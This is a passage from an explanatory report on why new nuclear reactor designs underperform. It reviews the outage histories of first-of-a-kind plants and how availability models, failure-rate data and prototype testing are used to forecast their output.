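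Russia's floating plant, *Akademik Lomonosov*, carries two small pressurized water reactors similar to those in an earlier generation of icebreakers. It supplies heat and power to Pevek, an Arctic town of about 5,000 people, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia's floating nuclear power plant passes one billion kWh*. The reactors have together averaged about 21 MW, a third of their capacity.

Much of the plant's unused capacity was available. In 2021 the second reactor could have supplied 87.1% of its maximum output but was connected for only 25.9% of the year, according to World Nuclear Association's *Akademik Lomonosov 2*. The small, isolated grid often didn't need both reactors. But low demand can't account for all the unused capacity. Lifetime availability at the end of 2024 was 61.1% for that reactor and 65.2% for its twin, according to World Nuclear Association's *Akademik Lomonosov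 1*. Availability was lowest in 2022 and 2023, when the plant was finishing its first fuel cycle and refuelling. Although the design had been used in ships for decades, the reactors' availability was well below the world average.

### What the lost output came from

These histories give little support to the common assumption that the risk in a new reactor lies in its physics, meaning that the chain reaction might behave differently from the calculations. The table below counts losses of roughly half a year or more of full output, as well as smaller ones that helped to close a plant permanently. It leaves out construction delays and cases where the cause is unclear, such as HTR-PM since 2023 and BN-800 in 2021.

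| Main cause | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected neutron physics | 0 | |
| Fuel or core structure | 2 | Taishan 1's worn fuel; Fort St. Vrain's shifting graphite |
| Leaks of coolant or water | 3 | Fort St. Vrain's bearings; Superphénix's storage tank; Monju's sodium pipe |
| Steam generators and steam pipes | 2 | Fort St. Vrain's cracked header; Dungeness B's corroded pipes |
| Pumps and other machinery | 3 | Sanmen 2's coolant pump; THTR-300's gas duct; Monju's fuel-handling device |
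| Turbines and generators | 0 | |
| Licensing and politics | 2 | Superphénix's stop in 1990–94; its closure |
| Low demand | 1 | *Akademik Lomonosov* |

Eight of the 13 losses came from leaks, steam equipment and machinery. Sorting the losses by cause involves some judgement, because several had more than one. For example, Superphénix's long stop began with an air leak, and politics contributed to THTR-300's closure. Putting those cases in different categories would change the counts in the middle of the table, but the top row would still be zero.

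France's Phénix, the smaller predecessor of Superphénix, is the best counterexample. In 1989 and 1990 its chain reaction weakened abruptly four times, and automatic systems shut it down. Investigators suspected that the fuel assemblies had briefly moved apart, but they never fully established the cause, and the reactor was off for much of the next few years. Adding Phénix to the table would put one case in or near the top row. The problems at Britain's Prototype Fast Reactor at Dounreay were more typical. According to the IAEA, they included an oil spill into the sodium, cracks in the heat exchangers, vibration, and core parts distorted by neutrons.

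Few of the problems came from physics, but that is only partly reassuring, because the choice of coolant affects how serious an ordinary fault becomes. Thermometer sleeves break in all kinds of plants. In a water-cooled reactor, this usually causes a small water leak and a repair, but at Monju it caused a sodium fire. Similarly, a leaking water bearing is a nuisance in most machines, but at Fort St. Vrain the water got into a graphite core that had to be dry.

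Six of the eight hardware failures involved a coolant or component that established light-water reactors do not have. The other two involved fairly ordinary equipment, the steam header at Fort St. Vrain and the steam pipes at Dungeness B.

No turbine or generator fault was large enough to count, although such faults cause some of the longest outages at established American plants. Turbine problems did occur, as at Olkiluoto 3, but other failures hurt these plants' performance far more. As operators fix the problems on the nuclear side of a new design, ordinary electrical equipment should account for a growing share of the failures that remain.

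Counting events also understates the effect of licensing and politics. Monju's owner could have repaired the broken pipe in a year or two, but the reactor stayed shut for more than 14 years. Superphénix lost four years of operation from 1990, mostly while waiting for permission to restart. At these two reactors, official and public reactions to technical faults caused more years of lost operation than the faults themselves. Designers can reduce the number of leaks, but they have little control over how a government responds to one.

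### How much weight the cases can bear

With so few plants, averages are close to useless. The four sodium-cooled power plants in the table average about 38%, counting Superphénix as 7% and Monju as 1.2%, but none of them came within 25 points of that. The two good results also came from the same site and operator, so they are not fully independent. These plants are therefore of limited use as a reference class for a new sodium-cooled design.

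The plants also had different purposes. The United States built EBR-II for research, and Japan built Monju as a prototype. HTR-PM is a demonstration plant. In 2023 its staff cut off its normal cooling as a test, which provided useful evidence about safety but produced no electricity. Fort St. Vrain, Dungeness B, the EPRs and the AP1000s were meant to sell power, so their capacity factors are fairer evidence of what a commercial buyer can expect.

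Failures attract more attention than uneventful successes, and that affects which plants appear in any list like this one. Adding the first units of South Korea's APR-1400 and Russia's VVER-1200, which are also recent large pressurized water reactors, would give a fuller picture of new water-cooled designs.

Early closure distorts the record too. Superphénix and THTR-300 closed in their early years, when most plants perform worst, so their lifetime figures include only the bad years. If the Soviet Union had closed BN-600 at the end of 1985, its lifetime capacity factor would have been 68.6% instead of 76.0%, and nobody would know that it could run at 85%. Superphénix might have improved in the same way after 1996. But an owner has to decide how many years of poor output to pay for while waiting to find out, and most of these plants lost funding or support before anyone could.

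## How reliability is calculated for a design on paper

Most of the large losses at first-of-a-kind plants came from leaks, steam equipment and machinery. Engineers know a good deal about how often ordinary pumps, pipes and turbines break, so they can try to estimate such losses before construction. They do this with an availability model, which uses the failure rates and repair times of a plant's parts to predict the share of time the whole plant will run. Developers cite the results to support the capacity factors they promise.

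### Building the model

An analyst begins by listing the systems the plant needs to generate power, such as the coolant pumps, steam generators, turbine, generator and control system. Each system needs two numbers. One is the mean time between failures (MTBF), counted in running hours, and the other is the mean time to repair (MTTR). Together they give the system's availability:

*A* = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

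For example, PROCESS, a British computer code that models hypothetical fusion power plants, includes a steam turbine much like a fission plant's. In *PROCESS*, Kovari, Fox and colleagues (2016) give the turbine a failure rate of 9.39 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and an average repair time of 96 hours. The mean time between failures is 1 divided by the failure rate, or about 10,650 hours, so the turbine is available 10,650 ÷ (10,650 + 96) = 99.1% of the time.

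The analyst then draws a diagram of which systems have to work together. If the plant stops whenever any one of them fails, the systems are "in series", and their availabilities multiply:

*A* (series) = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ

If any one of them can do the job alone, they are "in parallel", and the group fails only when all of them are down:

*A* (parallel) = 1 − (1 − *A*₁) × (1 − *A*₂) × … × (1 − *A*ₙ)

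Suppose a feedwater pump is available 98% of the time (*A* = 0.98). A plant with a single pump loses 2% of its running time to pump failures. With two pumps, either of which can supply the plant alone, the loss drops to 0.04%, or less than four hours a year. Some plants use an arrangement in between, such as three half-size pumps of which two must run. The chance at least two of three are working is 3*A*² − 2*A*³, or 99.88%.

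For large plants, analysts usually draw the same logic as a fault tree. It starts from the event "the plant stops" and branches down into the failures that could cause it. An "or" gate joins failures that can each cause the event above it, and an "and" gate joins failures that cause it only when they coincide. Software finds the smallest combinations of failures that stop the plant and adds up their probabilities.

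If a plant has five systems in series, each of which fails once in two years (17,520 hours) and takes 100 hours to repair, then each system is available 99.43% of the time. All five are working 97.2% of the time (0.9943 to the fifth power), so breakdowns stop the plant about 2.8% of the time, or roughly ten days a year.

Planned outages come last. PROCESS combines them with breakdowns in one formula, which works for any kind of plant:

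Availability = 1 − (*U*ₚ + *U*ᵤ − *U*ₚ × *U*ᵤ)

*U*ₚ is the share of time lost to planned outages and *U*ᵤ the share lost to unplanned ones. The last term prevents double counting, since a breakdown can't stop a plant that is already shut down. If the plant in the example spends 30 days of every 18-month cycle refuelling, *U*ₚ is 5.5% and the overall availability is 91.9%.

Suppose the same plant also has an unforeseen fault that stops it for six months once in ten years. That fault takes away 5% of running time, nearly twice as much as all five systems in the model combined, and lowers availability to about 87%. The forecast would then be more than four percentage points too high, even if every failure rate in the model were exactly right.

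### A model of an existing type of plant

In *Availability Evaluation of a Nuclear-Enabled Microgrid for a Data Center* (2026), Shorthill, Lantgios and Cheng of Idaho National Laboratory went through these steps for a typical 1,000 MW light-water reactor. They wanted to know how much backup a data centre would need if it relied on one reactor. They took ten kinds of event that shut reactors down and used American operating records to estimate how often each happens and how long it lasts.

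| Event | Times per year | Average hours off | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General faults that trip the reactor | 0.943 | 138 | 129.7 |
| Loss of the heat sink | 0.058 | 341 | 19.8 |
| Loss of feedwater | 0.070 | 188 | 13.1 |
| Seven rarer kinds of event | 0.042 | 117 | 5.0 |
| Total | 1.113 | | 167.6 |

These events cost 1.9% of the year. Refuelling for 37.75 days every 18 months costs another 6.9%, and the combined availability is 91.3%.

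That is almost exactly the median capacity factor of American reactors in 2023–2025. But the failure rates, repair times and refuelling length all came from American reactors, so the agreement mainly shows that the arithmetic works and that the list of events isn't missing anything large for this type of plant. A new design can't be checked this way because it has no operating record.

### Where failure rates come from

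Analysts can take failure rates for a new light-water reactor from the existing fleet, and good evidence supports doing this for individual parts. In its risk assessment FAQ, the NRC reports that it compared the component failure rates in earlier studies with operating records and found them generally consistent. Experts are not always too optimistic, since early analysts who used expert judgement to estimate how often disturbances such as reactor trips would occur set the rates too high.

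Engineers have much less data to borrow for other designs. *Advanced Reactor Risk-Informed Licensing*, by Oak Ridge National Laboratory researchers Vaddi and Yigitoglu (2026), examines this problem. The IAEA lists 68 designs that don't use ordinary water as coolant, but the United States has never had a commercial fleet of any such type. The records come from test reactors and laboratory loops, are often decades old, and in many cases describe what went wrong without giving enough running hours to calculate a failure rate.

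Sodium has the best records of the unusual coolants. The United States once kept a database of sodium components called CREDO, but its custodian lost it in the 1990s. Sandia National Laboratories was able to reconstruct it as the *Sodium System and Component Reliability Database (NaSCoRD)* after the Japan Atomic Energy Agency returned American raw data. NaSCoRD covers two reactors, EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility in Washington State, along with several test loops. Denman, Stuart and Jankovsky count more than 4,000 valves in *Sodium valve performance in the NaSCoRD database*. The database has only 117 pumps, of which 60 pumped sodium, according to Jankovsky, Stuart and Denman. Most of the data are from the 1960s to the 1980s, and a modern pump may be better made or simply different.

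The operating record for helium-cooled reactors comes from a handful of plants, such as Fort St. Vrain and THTR-300, so analysts also need data from other sources. Vaddi and Yigitoglu describe a French safety study of a gas-cooled fast reactor that drew on 14 databases. The study used existing failure rates for familiar components, adjusted rates for similar components, and "challenging" target values for completely new ones. The calculated result holds only if the new components meet those targets, and the targets are not evidence that anyone can build components that reliable.

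Reliability estimates for molten-salt reactors depend heavily on data from one reactor, the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, which ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969. A more recent source is a small salt loop at the University of New Mexico, which leaked in three places because of an undersized gasket, an under-tightened fitting, and a mistake in loading the salt. The leaks show some of the ways salt equipment fails, but a failure rate calculated from them would mostly reflect how carefully a university team assembled its loop.

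To make such judgements easier to check, Vaddi and Yigitoglu propose scoring how similar an old data source is to a new design:

*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Each *s* is the similarity on one feature, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is a weight that experts choose. The method was tried on Hermes, a salt-cooled reactor from the company Kairos Power, using three features. The 1960s experiment scores 1 for coolant, 1 for control of the salt's chemistry and 0.5 for temperature, so it averages 0.83 with equal weights. The university loop averages 0.50, but changing the weights can move that anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

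The trial left out materials, radiation and the age of the data. These could matter a great deal in a comparison with a reactor from the 1960s, so a score of 0.83 is probably too high. Vaddi and Yigitoglu say that analysts should use the scores only to choose sources, not to correct failure rates.

Where there are no data, analysts rely on judgement. When Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2021), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, have no other information about an uncertain input, they treat all values as equally likely within a range whose top is ten times its bottom. For a part with no spare, a tenfold range in the failure rate means a nearly tenfold range in lost output.

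### Updating a failure rate with few failures

As a new component gathers running time, the analyst can combine its own record with the borrowed one. The usual method is Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior estimate and shifts it as evidence arrives. For failure rates, the prior is normally a gamma distribution, a curve described by two numbers, *a* and *b*. It is convenient to think of them as *a* failures in *b* years of earlier experience. If the component then fails *n* times in *T* years, the new average estimate is:

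Updated rate = (*a* + *n*) ÷ (*b* + *T*)

Suppose an analyst expects a new sodium pump to fail once in ten years, and tests then provide ten pump-years of operating data. The table shows how the updated estimate of the failure rate depends on the number of failures in the tests and on how much the analyst trusts the prior estimate.

| Prior experience | Failures in ten new pump-years | Updated failures per year | 90% range |
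|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 10 pump-years | 0 | 0.05 | 0.003 to 0.15 |
| 1 failure in 10 pump-years | 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.39 |
| 50 failures in 500 pump-years | 0 | 0.098 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 50 failures in 500 pump-years | 3 | 0.104 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

Both priors have the same average, but the second, stronger one treats the borrowed record as fifty times as much evidence. Three failures in ten years double the estimate under the weak prior and barely change it under the strong one. An analyst who gives a long record of water pumps full weight when assessing a sodium pump is using a strong prior, and will be slow to notice if the sodium pump is worse.

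The method also gives a sensible estimate when a test has no failures. For zero failures in ten years, the weak prior gives a failure rate of 0.05 a year, whereas dividing failures by years would give an implausible rate of zero.

The uncertainty stays large when there is little data. If the pump has no spare and takes 500 hours to repair, a failure rate between 0.07 and 0.39 a year means the plant loses between 0.4% and 2.2% of its running time. A plant with several such components could easily miss its target by a few percentage points even without unforeseen faults.

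### Spare parts that fail together

The rule for parallel systems assumes that each part fails independently, but two identical pumps share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and often a power supply. The simplest way to allow for common-cause failure is the beta factor. It assumes that a fixed share *β* of each component's failures also disables the others:

Common-cause unavailability = *β* × unavailability of one component

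For redundant equipment within one system, Ayoub and colleagues use a *β* of between 2% and 20%. With a *β* of 10%, the two feedwater pumps that were each unavailable 2% of the time would both be unavailable 0.2% of the time because of shared failures and about 0.03% because of coinciding independent failures. The total of 0.23% is almost six times the 0.04% that the simple rule gives. Adding a third pump would reduce the time with no pump available to less than 0.001% if the pumps were independent, but only to 0.20% with the shared failures.

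PROCESS deals with the same problem by setting a minimum loss for its vacuum pumps, which applies however many spares the designer adds.

The data-centre study makes no such allowance. The data centre's load is 300 MW and each backup gas turbine supplies 52 MW, so it needs six turbines to carry the full load. With nine, Shorthill and colleagues calculate an availability of 99.99999%, or about three seconds without power a year. Their inputs include no event that stops all the turbines at once, and they left out transformers and distribution equipment for convenience. If the turbines shared a gas pipeline that failed for one hour every ten years, the failure would overlap with reactor outages for about 31 seconds a year on average, because the reactor is off 8.7% of the time. That is about ten times the total outage they calculated.

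Some common causes affect more than one system. Poor procedures or a weak safety culture, for example, can leave both the pumps and the electrical equipment badly maintained. Ayoub and colleagues, who note that most risk models omit such causes, include them with a *β* of 0.02% to 2%, based on their database of past events.

### Two studies of the same unbuilt plant

The American company NuScale Power has designed a small pressurized water reactor module. Several modules sit in one pool, and each has its own turbine, so the plant can keep producing power while staff refuel or repair one module. In *Highly Reliable Nuclear Power for Mission-Critical Applications*, Doyle, Haley and colleagues (2016), who worked for NuScale, calculated how reliable a plant with twelve 50 MW modules would be.

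In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer drew random failures day by day over 50,000 plant lifetimes of 60 years each.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | 10 days every 24 months | Company's expectation |
| Short outages | 1.34 per module a year, 1 to 25 days each | American reactor records |
| Long outages, with the module open | 0.0147 per module a year, 26 to 363 days each | American records, adjusted to the design |
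| Loss of the outside grid | 0.032 per plant a year | American records |
| Failures that stop 2, 6 or 12 modules | 0.01 a year for each kind | Engineering judgement |

The resulting capacity factor was 96.6%, with 90% of the simulated lifetimes between 96.0% and 97.0%.

The narrow range is misleading because the simulation always assumes that refuelling takes ten days every two years, or 1.4% of the time. The American average of about 37.5 days would take up 5.1% and lower the capacity factor to about 93%. Constellation, an American operator with unusually short outages, averaged 21.5 days in 2025, which would give a capacity factor of about 95%. A NuScale core has only 37 fuel assemblies, so a shorter outage is plausible, but no plant of this design is operating yet to confirm it.

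The company also made a stronger claim for customers who can't tolerate interruptions. All twelve modules run together only 67% of the time, but the plant could supply at least 100 MW with 99.99% probability if it had a direct line to the customer. Refuelling and ordinary breakdowns hardly affect the 99.99% figure, because they almost never stop many modules at once. It depends mainly on how often a shared system fails, and the estimate for that, once in a hundred years, has the weakest evidence of all the estimates.

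Dimitrov, of ETH Zurich, independently modelled a similar plant in *A Nested Monte Carlo Discrete-Event Framework for Multi-Module SMR Availability*. The plant has twelve modules of 77 MW, a later rating for the same design. The model contains 375 elements, with 30 in each module and 15 that serve the whole site. It includes common-cause failures and splits each repair into getting the spare part, doing the paperwork and carrying out the work. Repair crews are limited, so broken equipment sometimes has to wait.

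Over 200 simulated lifetimes of 60 years, the median capacity factor was 94.0%, and 90% of the results were between 91.0% and 95.3%. The company's figure of 96.6% is above that range. Different assumptions about repair can produce such a difference. In a separate set of ten-year simulations, changing from a standard repair organization to a fast one, with more crews and quicker delivery of parts, raised the median from 94.4% to 96.9%. Delivery time mattered more than the number of crews.

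Each percentage point is worth about $249 million in discounted revenue over the plant's life, so the gap between the two studies amounts to roughly $650 million.

Dimitrov also drew ten sets of failure rates and simulated twenty lifetimes with each, to separate uncertainty about the rates from chance variation between lifetimes. Chance affected the results more. This finding depends on how widely the failure rates could vary in the model, and those rates came from public records of light-water reactors. For a reactor with new kinds of pumps and fuel, the true rates could be much further from the estimates, and uncertainty about them might then matter more than chance.

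Dimitrov says the absolute values shouldn't "be read as plant forecasts". They are based on generic data and the assumption that each element can fail in only one way, and there is no operating plant of this kind to check them against.

### Targets and the evidence for them

The figures are easier to compare side by side.

| Plant | Calculated availability or capacity factor | Planned outages assumed | Where the failure rates came from |
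|---|---|---|---|
| Existing light-water type (Shorthill and colleagues) | 91.3% | 37.75 days every 18 months | Records of the same type |
| Twelve small modules (Dimitrov) | 94.0% | Each module every two years | Public light-water data |
| Twelve small modules (Doyle and colleagues) | 96.6% | 10 days per module every two years | Light-water records and judgement |

The estimates are higher for designs with less evidence behind them. Small modules may be more available, since they have fewer parts and refuel less often than every 18 months, the interval assumed for the large plant. But much of the company's advantage over the existing fleet comes from its ten-day refuelling outage, a goal that staff have not yet met.

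Developers further from building a plant can promise as much or more. *Deuterium-Tritium Levitated Dipole Fusion Power Plants* (2026) gives an availability of over 95% for a fusion design, assuming staff can easily swap its central magnet once a year. The swap and all other outages would have to fit into about 18 days a year.

A buyer can test any such target by calculating how many days of downtime it allows. A capacity factor of 95% leaves 36 days in two years for refuelling, breakdowns and everything else, and the average refuelling outage at an American reactor would use up all of them.

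### Predicted and observed core damage

This kind of calculation has a longer record in reactor safety. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts since the 1970s have used fault trees and component failure rates to estimate how often a reactor will suffer core damage. Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly enough to release dangerous amounts of radioactive material. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so analysts can compare their estimates with how often core damage has occurred.

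In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014), a physicist and critic of the industry's figures, counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima Daiichi, two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. That is an average of one per 1,906 reactor-years. The table shows how many accidents each published estimate would imply if it applied to all the reactors in that period.

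| Estimate | Core damage once in | Accidents expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Russian VVER at Kudankulam, India | 10 million reactor-years | 0.0015 |
| AP1000 | 2 million reactor-years | 0.008 |
| EPR | 1.4 million reactor-years | 0.011 |
| Typical operating American reactor | 20,000 reactor-years | 0.8 |
| Highest recent estimates for American reactors | 10,000 reactor-years | 1.5 |

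Raju uses Bayesian updating to calculate the probability that the true rate is as low as one in 10 million. Even with Fukushima counted as a single accident, that probability is about 4 in 10²⁴. Raju concludes that the industry's estimates are wrong, even after allowing for steady improvements in safety. Raju also thinks the industry's resistance to liability for accidents suggests that companies don't believe the estimates either. This argument is weak, because a company might refuse liability for even a very unlikely accident if the damages could bankrupt it.

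The NRC rejects the comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Reactors differ in design, site and regulation, and owners have changed them a great deal since the early accidents. The NRC considers such statistics too coarse for regulatory decisions, though it accepts that a large gap should make analysts re-examine their methods.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, gives some independent support to the NRC's point about improvement. It reports that accidents costing more than $20 million have become rarer per reactor since the 1970s, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl.

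Raju's test counts most against applying figures like one in a million to reactors in general. It is weaker evidence about the EPR and AP1000, since no reactor of either design had started up by 2012. A fairer test compares a prediction with the reactors it was about. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, implied one accident in about 20,000 reactor-years at American plants. American light-water reactors have had one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number over that period was 0.19, and if accidents happen at random, the chance of at least one was about 17%. So the American record doesn't refute the prediction or do much to confirm it.

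The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with the estimates, but the result depends on what counts as an accident. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events, depending on how Fukushima is treated, whereas a rate of one in 10,000 would lead us to expect about one. With 1.5 expected, as in the bottom row of the table, the chance of three or more independent accidents is about 20%, and the chance of six or more is only about 0.5%. The record is therefore strong evidence that the estimates are too low for the world's past fleet only if the smaller meltdowns in France and East Germany are included.

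One likely reason is that the calculations treat linked events as independent. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue that the usual methods can't account for links between the event that starts an accident and the equipment meant to stop it, and that this biases the results downwards. Fukushima is a clear example. Raju points out that it had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, twelve would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled twelve at once, after the earthquake that caused it had cut off the grid power they were meant to replace.

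Availability is easier to predict than core damage in one respect, because reactors trip about once a year and a fleet soon produces enough trips to check the estimated rate. But the outages that ruined the records of plants like Superphénix and Monju are rare and long, and often involve several linked problems. They resemble core-damage accidents more than routine trips, so there is little reason to think models estimate them any better than they estimate core damage.

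### What the models leave out

A fault tree contains only the failures that someone thought of. In 1975, for example, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The final version of the Reactor Safety Study, published the same year, gave only a cursory analysis of what the fire meant for risk, and analysts developed detailed fire models later. American analysts began to study accidents during shutdown in earnest only after a French study had found that the risk could be comparable to the risk at full power. Analysts have been making such corrections to light-water models for fifty years, but have made few or none to a model of a new type of reactor. Such a model would probably miss a problem like the shifting graphite columns at Fort St. Vrain.

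The NRC acknowledges this gap. The high end of a published range for core damage frequency is typically at least ten times the low end, yet the range usually reflects only uncertainty about the failure rates. Analysts rarely quantify errors in the model itself, and typically don't quantify "unknown unknowns" at all.

Repair times are another weak point because they depend on whether people can reach the broken part. For a fusion plant, where radiation keeps staff away, PROCESS estimates the time to replace the main internal parts as:

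Months = 21 ÷ *N*^0.9 + 2

Maintenance of the DEMO fusion power plant would take 23 months with one robotic system and about eight with four working at once. The calculation includes two extra months for radiation to fall and for restart preparations. According to *Maintenance Duration Estimate for a DEMO Fusion Power Plant* (2014), reaching 75% availability, often quoted as the minimum for a commercial fusion plant, would require highly developed robots and a lot of parallel work.

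Fission plants have a milder version of the same problem. NuScale's steam generators are inside the reactor vessel, so staff have to open the module to repair them, and the plant has only one tool for taking modules apart. Doyle and colleagues include the queue for this tool in their simulation, but their repair times come from large reactors whose steam generators are outside the vessel. They expect these times to be too long for a module, because it has fewer systems. That may be true of most repairs, but the times could be too short for repairs deep inside the module.

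Analysts also usually assume that a plant restarts when the repair is finished, although in practice it may need a regulator's permission. If a leak happens once in 20 years and takes a month to fix, the plant loses 0.4% of its running time. If the authorities then keep it shut for two more years, it loses 10.4%. Monju stayed shut for more than 14 years after its leak, and records of component repairs would not have led an analyst to assume such a long shutdown.

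An analyst can add an allowance for such events by multiplying a guess at how often they happen by a guess at how long they last. The history of earlier plants is a better guide to both than the component databases. Leaving out the allowance amounts to assuming that these events cause no losses.

### Using models to compare designs

Many modellers would reply that predicting a plant's output was never the main purpose. The NRC says that risk assessments do not make predictions. It often uses them to calculate how much a proposed change would alter a plant's risk. Many of the errors are the same before and after the change, so they largely cancel out when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

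The same applies to availability. A model that ignores a six-month shutdown can still help a designer decide whether to buy a second feedwater pump, if the shutdown would happen with either one pump or two. Dimitrov used the small-module simulation in this way, cutting the failure rate of one group of components at a time to a fifth of its original value. Improving the turbines and generators raised the median capacity factor by 2.05 points, and improving the shared control system raised it by 1.12. But for the unluckiest plants, at the 5th percentile, improving the control system raised the capacity factor more, by 1.30 points compared with 1.03, because control system failures are rare but stop every module. An owner who couldn't withstand a decade of very low output might therefore improve the control system first.

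Even comparisons between these results need care, because each result comes from only 50 simulated runs. In a third test, on the cooling-water system, the worst outcomes seemed to get worse, which Dimitrov attributes to chance. The gap of 0.27 points between the control system and the turbines at the 5th percentile could also be partly due to chance.

Comparison also works much less well between different types of reactor, because the losses that the models leave out are unlikely to be equal. Suppose a model predicts an availability of 93% for a sodium-cooled plant and 91% for a light-water plant. If faults and delays outside the model lower availability by ten percentage points at the sodium plant and two at the light-water plant, the real figures are 83% and 89%, and a buyer who relied on the model would have chosen the plant with the lower availability.

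## What component tests and prototypes can show

Availability models leave out faults that nobody has thought of, and engineers mostly discover those by building things. In June 1953 Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, wrote a memo about this for officials who had to choose between reactor projects without knowing the technical details. In it he contrasted "academic" reactors, which exist only as studies, with "practical" reactors, which are being built. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and quick to build, and needs hardly any development. A practical reactor is large, complicated, expensive and behind schedule. It needs an "immense amount of development on apparently trivial items", and corrosion is a particular problem.

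Rickover gave two reasons why officials hear too much good news about reactor designs. A mistake on paper can be erased, but fixing one in a real reactor takes people, time and money. People who have struggled with real reactors also "speak less and worry more", while designers whose reactors exist only on paper have more time to promote them.

Later experience fits this argument. Developers have forecast some of the highest availabilities for designs that are far from operating. Problems with apparently trivial parts, such as a thermometer sleeve at Monju and the bearings at Fort St. Vrain, caused large losses of output.

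The memo is much less useful for predicting which designs will fail, because every successful reactor was once academic. Someone applying its list to the AP1000 and the EPR before either was built would probably have been more suspicious of the AP1000, which looked simpler because it had fewer pumps and valves. The AP1000's pumps did need a lot of work, as Rickover would have expected. But by the end of 2023 the first two AP1000s had capacity factors of about 90%, compared with 49% for the first EPR. Rickover also had a stake, since the Navy was building its own reactors. The memo contains his experience and opinion but no data.

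### From a metal sample to a whole plant

Idaho National Laboratory's *Neutrons*, a chapter from a history of its site, describes the traditional way to develop a reactor. Scientists first test whether the idea works. Engineers then build a prototype, usually below full size, to try out fuels and components. A demonstration plant follows, large enough to show operating costs and test the components over a long period. The full-scale plant comes last. Engineers also test materials, single components and whole cooling circuits without a working reactor.

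Materials tests come earliest and cost least. The Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho had about a hundred holes for samples. A sample close to the core could receive as many neutrons in a week as it would in a year in an ordinary reactor, so researchers soon learned whether a metal would weaken or a fuel element would swell or bend.

Component tests can rule out a bad idea before anyone spends much money on it. When scientists at Argonne National Laboratory irradiated diphenyl, an organic liquid they were considering as a coolant, it gave off bubbles of gas that absorbed neutrons and then turned into black gum. The result ruled out diphenyl but not every organic coolant. Canada later ran a research reactor called WR-1 on a different organic liquid for about twenty years.

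In a component test, engineers run a pump, valve or control rod drive at its working temperature for thousands of hours or cycles, then take it apart to look for wear. This is a good way to find leaks, weak seals and manufacturing faults. But a pump on a test stand usually has clean fluid, a steady power supply and engineers watching it. In a plant it is also exposed to debris, vibration from neighbouring pipes, and sudden stops when something else fails.

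A non-nuclear loop joins the components into a complete cooling circuit, sometimes at full scale, with electric heaters in place of the fuel. It can reveal pipes that expand unevenly, parts that vibrate in the flow, and controls that work against each other. It can't reproduce radiation damage or the effect of core temperature on the chain reaction. Repair times on a loop also underestimate those in a reactor, because there is no radiation to keep staff away from the broken part.

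A small prototype adds the chain reaction, so its staff learn how the fuel behaves over several cycles, how long refuelling takes, and how hard it is to maintain radioactive equipment. A demonstration plant near commercial size adds a full-size turbine, a grid connection and usually a commercial operator, so it is the first test of something close to the availability a buyer would get. Its record still covers only one plant and may include time spent on experiments.

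### What changes with size and age

A small prototype can mislead even if its parts are identical to the commercial plant's. Suppose each steam generator tube has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year. A prototype with 500 tubes will have a leak about once in twenty years, so its staff may never see one. A commercial plant with 10,000 of the same tubes will have about one leak a year.

Larger parts also behave differently. Engineers use the Reynolds number to judge whether a fluid will flow in the same pattern at two different sizes:

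Reynolds number = density × speed × pipe width ÷ viscosity

In a one-tenth-scale model with the same fluid, the flow has to be ten times faster to keep this number the same. But the pressure a flow exerts on an object rises with the square of its speed, so the pressure on a part in the model would be 100 times too high. Testers have to choose which effects to reproduce and calculate the others. The main argument for paying for a full-size test is that it avoids this problem.

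The effects of aging are harder to test because engineers can speed up some kinds of damage but not others. A sample given a year's dose of neutrons every week receives forty years' worth in forty weeks, but it does not go through forty years of corrosion, or of heating and cooling as the plant starts and stops.

For chemical ageing, engineers often raise the temperature and estimate how much faster the reaction goes:

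Acceleration = e^[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1/*T*ᵤ − 1/*T*ₜ)]

*T*ᵤ is the temperature in use and *T*ₜ the temperature in the test, both in kelvins. *E* is the energy barrier of the reaction, and *k* is a physical constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. For a part that works at 300°C, a test at 350°C speeds up ageing about 5.1 times if *E* is 1 electronvolt. If *E* is 0.6, the factor is only 2.7, and if it is 1.4, 9.7. A two-year test could therefore represent about five to nineteen years of service. The formula also assumes that the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures.

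Some faults take years to appear. Fuel wear shut down Taishan 1 in its third year of commercial operation, and EDF found the cracks at Civaux when the plant was about twenty years old. Two years of successful prototype operation would not have revealed either problem.

### The Navy's two prototypes

In the late 1940s the US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines but did not know which coolant to use, so it developed two reactors at once. Westinghouse worked on one cooled by pressurized water, and General Electric worked on one cooled by sodium. *A Small But Nagging Point* (Davis 2016) quotes Rickover's testimony to Congress ten years later: "we thought sodium had a better chance of working than water". So Rickover, who wrote the 1953 memo, had not been able to pick the better design on paper either.

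Rickover was in a hurry and skipped most of the usual steps. Westinghouse built a full-scale prototype on land in Idaho while a shipyard in Connecticut was building the submarine, USS *Nautilus*. The prototype reactor had the same dimensions as the submarine's and sat inside a replica of two sections of the hull, with a tank of water around the reactor section.

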